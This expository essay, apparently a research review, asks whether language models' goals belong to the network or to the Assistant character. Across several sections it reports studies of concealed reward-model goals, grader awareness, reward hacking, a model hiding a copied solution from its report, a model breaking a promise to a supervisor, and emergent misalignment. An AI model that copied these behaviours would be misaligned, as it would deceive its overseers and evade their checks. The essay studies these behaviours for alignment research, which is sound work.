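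This account explains the 100 dialogues as well as the goal-directed reading does, so they provide little evidence about whether the model has a goal. The chocolate result supports the account's claim about habits, but only for chocolate, and even there the habit was only part of the cause.

The suppression results count more strongly against a simpler deflationary view, in which the model has only separate habits. To illustrate with invented probabilities, the fall from 42% to 6% might have a probability of 0.1 if the model had only habits, since suppressing a state they did not share should have left most of them unchanged, and 0.7 if it had either a goal or a general description of the Assistant. The result would then favour a shared state over separate habits by a factor of 7, but it would not help distinguish the goal from the description.

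A description of the Assistant could be a list of behaviours, such as putting chocolate in recipes and adding rhymes to poems, or a rule that the Assistant does whatever reward models score highly. A model with only the list has no use for further information about what reward models favour. A model that follows the rule has to represent what is currently rewarded and choose its behaviour to fit. A deflationist who says the model follows the rule has therefore accepted most of what the representational standard requires. The main remaining disagreement is whether the aim belongs to the model or to the Assistant as a character.

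### Changing what the model believes about rewards

The list and the rule predict different behavior when the model's beliefs change. Suppose researchers convince the model that reward models now penalize rhymes after poems. If the model follows a list of what the Assistant does, it should keep adding them, but if it follows the rule, or has the corresponding aim, it should stop.

| Change | Separate habits | Description as a list | Rule or aim of pleasing reward models |
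|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers suppress the bias features | Little effect | Fewer biased answers | Fewer biased answers |
| The model comes to believe that rhymes after poems now lower the score | Still adds them | Still adds them | Stops adding them |
| The model comes to believe that some new behaviour raises the score | No effect | No effect | Starts doing it |

The added rhyme is a better subject for this test than the chocolate. The model has a strong habit of recommending chocolate, so it might keep doing so even if it had the aim and knew that chocolate no longer helped.

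The earlier finding about new biases in the prompt is a version of the last row. It counts against the list, but less strongly than it seems to, because a model may treat a stated preference as an instruction. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a capable model may also recognise the stated preference as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

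They therefore change the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what different parties prefer. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, since the model could then simply imitate what it had read. In one set of documents, the automated grader used in training rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy of the model receives documents with the two preferences exchanged. The measure is

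gap = rate of the style when the grader rewards it and users don't − rate of the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. The contrast is necessary because, in the group's early experiments, when the documents mentioned only one party's preference, models inferred that the others probably shared it. A model trying to please users would then also change its style and appear to care about the grader.

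Højmark and colleagues tried the method on versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but can finish the job only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

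That is good evidence against fixed habits in the late version, because a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not depend on what the grader rewards. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and further training on documents could have changed the model in unintended ways. It is also purely behavioural, so it does not show which internal state is responsible.

For the model with the concealed goal, researchers could combine the two methods. They would first change its belief about what reward models favour. If its behaviour changed to match, they would suppress the bias features again. If that removed the new behaviour, the features would be passing on the model's current belief about rewards rather than just a fixed list. This would be considerably stronger evidence for a goal than any of the three graphs.

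### What a planted goal can stand for

Marks and colleagues deliberately gave the model this aim, so finding it is not evidence of how often ordinary assistants have hidden aims. The case is mainly useful for checking the method, because the researchers knew roughly what the right answer was, and the attribution graphs agreed with it.

They also knew what to look for, an advantage that might not carry over to other cases. The bias feature was easy to label because the training data contained documents about those biases. An aim that develops by itself during training may have no such documents, in which case researchers could not use them to label a feature. One part of the search would not require a suspicion in advance, however. Lindsey and colleagues suggest listing the features tied to the chat format in any model to find the most deeply ingrained traits of its Assistant.

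Planted traits may also be unusually easy to detect. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the probabilities that a model gave to each token before and after training that planted 52 biases of the same kind. The tokens most strongly associated with the training included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the biases. "AI" was also near the top, which points to the theme that the biases share. This method requires a copy of the model from before the training, but no attribution graph.

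*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found something similar inside models. The researchers studied 33 models that narrow further training had given some special property, such as a false belief about baking or a love of cats. They had trained 20 of these models themselves, and other groups had trained the rest. The concealed-goal model was not among them. For each model they computed

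d = average of (h_after − h_before)

over 10,000 unrelated texts, where h_before and h_after are the vectors in the middle layer before and after the special training. They looked only at the first five tokens of each text. When they added d to the vectors of the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about "a cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to such results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

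The researchers suspect a form of overfitting in which the network learned to keep a theme active everywhere because all the training examples shared it. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the trace. The bias feature may have been active in all 100 dialogues for a similar reason, and not because a real aim would have to be active all the time. The cases do differ, since the cat and baking traces appeared in random web text, whereas the bias feature almost vanished without the chat format. But an aim that arises during ordinary, varied training might well be active only where it is useful, and a search for features that are always on would then miss it.

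Lindsey and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from a search that finds no hidden goal, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose their method detected a hidden goal in a quarter of the models that had one, roughly its success rate on prompts, and never gave a false alarm. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a model had a hidden goal should still put the chance at about 7.7% after an unsuccessful search.

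### Grader awareness that nobody planted

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of a product that share the same weights, provides evidence about states that arose by themselves. During training, the model sometimes seemed aware that an automated grader would score its work. Anthropic investigated this in coding tasks, using a version of the model somewhat different from the released one.

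The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns the internal activity at one token into a description in words. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and had a Claude model judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The descriptions usually noted only that a grader existed. In some cases, the model appeared to be considering how the grader would interpret its actions. It almost never mentioned any of this in its text.

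One transcript from the automated monitoring of Mythos 5 looks a lot like concealment. While working on some code, the model found the finished solution in the project's history. It copied from the solution, justified a choice as ordinary engineering, and left the source out of its final report. The tool-generated description at that point was of reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice". These tools sometimes invent details, and this is one transcript, so the description may not reflect the model's private motive.

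Anthropic checked the descriptions with simple probes. For each probe, it took the difference between the model's activity on "The Assistant is writing code:" and its activity on a version that added that the code would be graded, and used that difference as a direction. Transcripts that the first method had flagged also scored higher on these directions. Both methods might still respond to grading as a topic, whether or not the model was acting on it.

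Steering gives better evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the directions in training tasks where graders were easiest to exploit, the model less often presented minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. The scores for its behaviour also fell, most of all with the direction most specific to exploiting a grader. The content of its solutions stayed largely the same, so the state mainly influences how the model presents its work.

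These results differ from the planted case in ways that matter for finding natural goals with the same methods. Grader awareness was concentrated in certain kinds of training task and was low in transcripts of real use, whereas the planted feature was active in every dialogue. Grader awareness also became more common as training went on. Anthropic could not measure it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activity into features much as a transcoder does, even though it influenced behaviour and a closely related method had found the planted biases. Either the autoencoder had no suitable features, or the researchers failed to recognise them.

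Other reports offer similar evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered open models along a direction for being under evaluation. The models then said more often that they were being tested, though the size of the increase varied by model.

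A model can believe it is being graded without having the goal of getting a good grade. The Mythos results would also make sense if the model had learned one writing style for graded work and another for everything else, much as people write more formally in an exam without thinking about the examiner at each sentence. Anthropic found some support for this kind of explanation when it edited training prompts to look more like real use. The three habits became rarer, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so other cues in the prompts must also contribute to the habits.

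The steering experiment only removed grader awareness. Anthropic describes the opposite experiment, strengthening the awareness to see whether the model exploits its tasks more, but reports no results from it. If the model then looked for new ways to raise its score, and changed its methods when its beliefs about the grader changed, a learned style would no longer be enough to explain its behaviour.

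## Whether a goal belongs to the model or to the character it plays

Someone can accept that the model with the concealed goal chooses its behaviour to earn high scores from reward models, and still deny that the network has that aim. On this view, the aim belongs to the Assistant, a character whose lines the network writes, just as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the script. This view keeps most of the goal-directed reading's claims about behaviour.

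### Aims that belong to characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from the simplest way to build a chatbot, which is to give a base model a hidden prompt before the conversation. The prompt introduces a dialogue, describes a helpful assistant and includes a few sample exchanges. The most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say, so the model gives helpful answers even though nobody has trained it to help.

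They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. The text before the reply is the same both times, so the model's vectors at those positions are the same too, and a choice stored there should have led to the same object. Evidently the model had not chosen one. (This is a fact about one game, not about language models in general. Haiku does settle on "rabbit" in advance, and a model that wrote its object down in hidden reasoning would stick to it.)

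Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the character. The model doesn't commit to a single role but keeps open all the roles that fit the text so far, and narrows them down as the conversation continues:

P(next word | text) = Σ over characters of P(character | text) × P(next word | text, character)

This is the same formula as the one for the endings of a couplet, with characters in place of endings, so it holds whether or not anything inside the network represents a character. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether anything does.

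Shanahan and colleagues call the network a simulator and the characters simulacra, terms from an account that appeared on an online forum in 2022. Proponents of this account compare the network to the laws of physics, which govern how a bird builds a nest without wanting a nest. In the same way, the network can produce a character who wants something without wanting it itself. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down", and that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals.

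The argument has roughly these steps:

1. The same network can write for characters whose aims conflict.
2. If the network had an aim of its own, that aim would show whichever character it was writing for.
3. No such aim shows.
4. So the aims in the text belong to the characters, and the network has none.

A character's aims still have consequences that one can test. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot, trained before the 2022 World Cup, that names France as the reigning champions. If it were making things up, its answer would vary when someone regenerated the reply. If it were playing an honest person with outdated knowledge, it would keep naming France. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer might also be consistent within a conversation, but it would lie about a car's age to a buyer who doesn't know the age and about its mileage to a buyer who doesn't know the mileage. A person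 could expose it by playing both buyers.

### Does role-play need a player?

The first step is true, at least of base models. In an example from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To write a plausible next sentence, the model has to take account of what both of them want.

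A network's ability to voice conflicting characters doesn't establish that it has no aims of its own. A novelist can write convincing lines for both a murderer and a detective while having an aim, such as finishing the book by spring, that shows in neither character.

A better argument for the simulator account comes from pretraining. Under teacher forcing, the network's output never affects its next input, so pretraining cannot reward the network for influencing anything. That includes steering conversations towards predictable text and resisting being switched off, which we might expect from a network that wanted to predict text well. This is a reason to doubt that a base model has aims of its own.

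Shevlin objects to the role-play analogy in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*. When an improvising actor plays an angry man, the actor's real intention to seem angry explains the lines. Characters are predictable because authors and actors use their minds to work out what those characters would do. If the network has no beliefs or intentions, something else must explain why treating a chatbot as a character predicts its behavior so well.

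One possible answer is that a language model's output resembles a story written in exquisite corpse, a Surrealist parlour game in which each player adds to the story after seeing only a fragment of it. The result often makes sense although nobody intended it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, but not current assistants, which keep a stable personality, take in new information and cooperate with other systems.

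His objection shows that something in the network must keep track of what the character believes and wants, but not that there is a second set of aims behind the character's. For example, a program that predicts one grandmaster's chess moves has to work out what would help that player win, but it doesn't have to want anyone to win.

However, the state that tracks the character's aim belongs to the network and helps select its output, which is all the representational standard requires. When the network writes a story about two rivals, each aim helps select only one character's actions, so it is natural to attribute the aims to the characters. In a deployed assistant, the network writes nearly everything as one character, so "the network has a state that pursues this outcome" and "the network plays someone who pursues this outcome" describe almost the same facts.

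Whether a goal belongs to the model or to its character matters less once the system can act. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a part. A user who sends money to a chatbot that is role-playing a fraudster still loses the money. Ownership still matters for prediction, because changing the character should remove a goal that belongs to the character but might not remove one that belongs to the model.

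### One character by default

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and warned that further training might make the simulator harder to distinguish from the character. Marks and colleagues argue that the distinction largely holds after that training. In their persona selection model, the network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

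Behavioural evidence from Ward and colleagues fits this. Fine-tuned models scored higher and more consistently than base models on their tests of helpful and harmless intentions, but a few worked examples in the prompt brought some of the base models up to similar scores. It seems that these base models could already play the character when prompted, and that post-training made it permanent.

In its purest form, the theory treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

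P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) × P(character)

Suppose training rewards the model for inserting security holes into code that a user asked for. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a careful character would do this in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%, and that the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of the careful character. Each example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so after three examples the odds are about 12 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. A malicious character would also do harm in other ways, so we should expect the model to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code.

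Betley and colleagues observed this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. The theory also explains a remedy. Models trained on the same code did not become broadly misaligned when the user's requests explicitly asked for insecure code. A careful character and a malicious one are about equally likely to fulfill such a request, so the training hardly changes the odds of one over the other.

Marks and colleagues think the pure form is somewhat too strong, because post-training also creates a few features that the base model lacks. In one study they cite, these were less than 1% of all features. Most of the rest carry over from pretraining, including a direction called the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues described in 2025. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Steering a chat model away from that end makes it appear to forget that it is an AI. However,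 inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over.

A small case study shows that playing a character can keep a model from giving an answer it is otherwise able to give. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and asked to play with blocks. When told that it was a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

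In the attribution graph, "preschool student" activates features for young children, although the prompt mentions no age. These lead to features for playing the role of a child, which promote "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributes. It was inactive when the model, playing a preschooler, answered a question about the square root of 25, and strengthening it there made a refusal more likely. In a separate test, the researcher asked Haiku its age. Haiku normally answers that it is an AI called Claude, but with one child feature steered to three times its strength, it answered "I'm 5 years old!"

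Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single graph. It supports the claim that features for a character can determine what the model writes, but it concerns the character's ignorance, which is not a goal. Some of the features respond specifically to the Assistant playing a part on request, which suggests that the network may represent an actor as well as the part. That actor would be the Assistant, which is itself a character, so the graph does not show whether anything plays the Assistant.

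### Persona features and learned misbehaviour

Larger studies have looked inside models with emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers, each set about one subject, such as health or car maintenance. They then gave the models 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

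To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after the training, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.
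3. They subtracted the same features from the misaligned models.

Steering with the strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, caused misalignment in the original model and suppressed it in the misaligned ones. The suppression is more informative, because the researchers had selected the features for their effect on the original model. In pretraining text, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Training the misaligned models on about 200 good answers fully suppressed the misalignment.

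*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave at rates of up to 62% and returned misaligned models nearly to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

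In both studies, the researchers chose the features by comparing models before and after the harmful training, so the features might only describe the result of that training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any harmful training and comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. This is better evidence that the training draws on characters the model already had.

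These results suggest that the model is playing a character when it misbehaves in this way, rather than that the network has acquired a new aim from scratch. But a persona feature is weaker evidence of a goal than the "rabbit" state was, because it seems to represent a manner or a type of person rather than an outcome. A model could suggest robbing a bank because a villain would, without choosing any steps in order to harm the user.

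Simple selection also does not fully explain emergent misalignment. If training only replaced one character with another, the model should still be able to play all the others as well as before. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by having models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the roles of 100 people, ten times each. They compared four model families before training, after training on insecure code, and after training on secure code.

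| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the distribution of answers, average of four families | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Loss of consistency within a role, average of four families | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o answers at either end of the scale (19% before training) | 48% | 73% |

Training on insecure code made the roles cruder and less stable but did not detectably lower scores on a general knowledge test. Much of the instability also appeared after harmless training, so only the additional instability can be attributed to the harmful content.

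Costa and Vicente also recorded one of the models' internal activity under 1,000 role descriptions and computed

participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the amount of variation along direction i. If the roles differ equally along ten directions and no others, the ratio is 10, and if they differ along only one, it is 1. The ratio was lower after insecure code than in either comparison model, most clearly in the last layers.

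So narrow training on the Assistant's answers can damage machinery that all the characters share. That makes the boundary between the Assistant and the network less clean than the theatre analogy suggests. But it is not evidence that the network acquired an aim which every character now serves. In that case one might expect the characters' answers to move closer together, whereas the differences between their average answers grew by 70%. (A moral questionnaire is admittedly a blunt way to look for a shared aim, and more extreme answers can increase such differences by themselves.)

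### Looking for an aim that outlasts the character

Marks and colleagues describe several views of what might stand behind the Assistant. The table below uses their names for these views, and its last column gives a finding that would support each one.

| View | Where the aims are | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only in the characters | Changing the character removes the aim |
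| Router | In the characters, and in a simple mechanism that switches between them | The switches serve an end that no character has |
| Actor | In another human-like character who plays the Assistant | The Assistant's behaviour bends towards that character's aims |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a mask) | In the network itself | Very different characters all work towards the same outcome |

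In the router example, a goal could belong to the system even if none of its characters had it. Suppose training rewards keeping users engaged, and the network learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if no character cared about it. This example is hypothetical, and Marks and colleagues report no model that works this way.

A model's statements about its goals don't help much in deciding whether a goal belongs to the model or to its character. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard goal of dangerous AIs in thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded such a goal. The network probably produced a goal that would fit a fictional AI with a secret.

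When the network isn't writing the Assistant's part, it usually behaves like a base model. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. The bias features in the model with the concealed goal were also nearly absent outside the chat format. Both results suggest that what a model learns in post-training is mostly attached to the Assistant.

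The main exception is an experiment in which researchers wrote a message where a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one version, heads means a simple probability problem, which the model prefers, and tails means calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the network has to continue the *user's* message. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails about the same probability, but Sonnet 4.5 gave heads 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 prompts, which paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails, the model systematically favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

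This is good evidence that the post-trained network is no longer a neutral predictor, and it is the closest this research comes to finding a preference that extends beyond the character. But Marks and colleagues point out several possible explanations. The network might have acquired the Assistant's preferences as its own. It might have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits might leak into other text, with no aim involved other than the Assistant's.

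In the published coin example, the disliked task is also dangerous, so the network might be avoiding the topic rather than seeking the pleasant task. Sonnet 4.5 avoids some dangerous content even outside the chat format. When given the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, it always changes the subject. Repeating the example with disliked tasks that are tedious but not dangerous would help distinguish the two explanations.

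A stronger test would have the network write for characters who want opposite results, such as one user who hopes for heads and another who hopes for tails, and check whether the coin still lands on the side the Assistant prefers. Researchers could then steer the network away from the Assistant's end of the Assistant Axis. If the preference disappeared, leakage would be the likely explanation. If it remained, and the network also found new ways to bring about the same outcome when researchers blocked the usual one, that would be substantial evidence that the network has a goal of its own. None of these studies reports such a result, and Marks and colleagues don't think the existing observations strongly favour any one view.

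### Whether long reinforcement learning weakens the role-play reading

Reinforcement learning removes the simulator account's best argument, because the network now generates text and training rewards it for the results. The Sokoban network and networks that play Go learned to pursue targets this way, with no human characters to imitate. Enough training of this kind could in principle give a language model aims that belong to no character.

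Marks and colleagues expect post-training, at least for now, to make a model reuse characters it learned in pretraining rather than develop a separate way of pursuing goals. A pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, and adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one. Post-training also consists almost entirely of conversations in which a capable, human-like character could behave as required. This argument is weaker for training on tasks that no human character would perform, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data.

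It is unclear how much reinforcement learning adds. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the theory did not become noticeably worse at predicting assistants' behaviour in 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training.

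Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by training OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers on one subject. The model received only a score, so it had no villainous text to copy, but it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona, whereas the original model often mentioned its role as ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning seems to have worked here by selecting a character. But the training was narrow, and the researchers chose versions saved before the models became too incoherent, so the result may not hold for long training on difficult tasks.

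More realistic training had a different effect. When the same group trained a model to exploit loopholes in real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The character reading can accommodate this result too, because the model may be playing a contractor who cuts corners instead of a villain. But one can find a suitable character for almost any behaviour after the fact, so the reading is testable only if it specifies in advance which character a given kind of training will select.

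Two results from the previous section suggest that long training on tasks strengthens some goal-like behaviour. Grader awareness spread in Mythos, and o3 became more responsive to the grader's preferences. Both results could mean that the network is acquiring a goal, but they are equally consistent with the Assistant character becoming anxious to pass tests, because the researchers studied the models only in the Assistant's role.

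In the coin experiment, Marks and colleagues compared only the base model with the finished one, so nobody knows whether the preference came from imitating good answers or from reinforcement learning. Researchers could repeat the test on versions saved throughout training and add a coin flip between a task with an easily fooled grader and one with a strict grader. If the network increasingly favoured the easily fooled grader as training progressed, even in messages written by characters who would prefer the strict one, the role-play reading would be much harder to defend.
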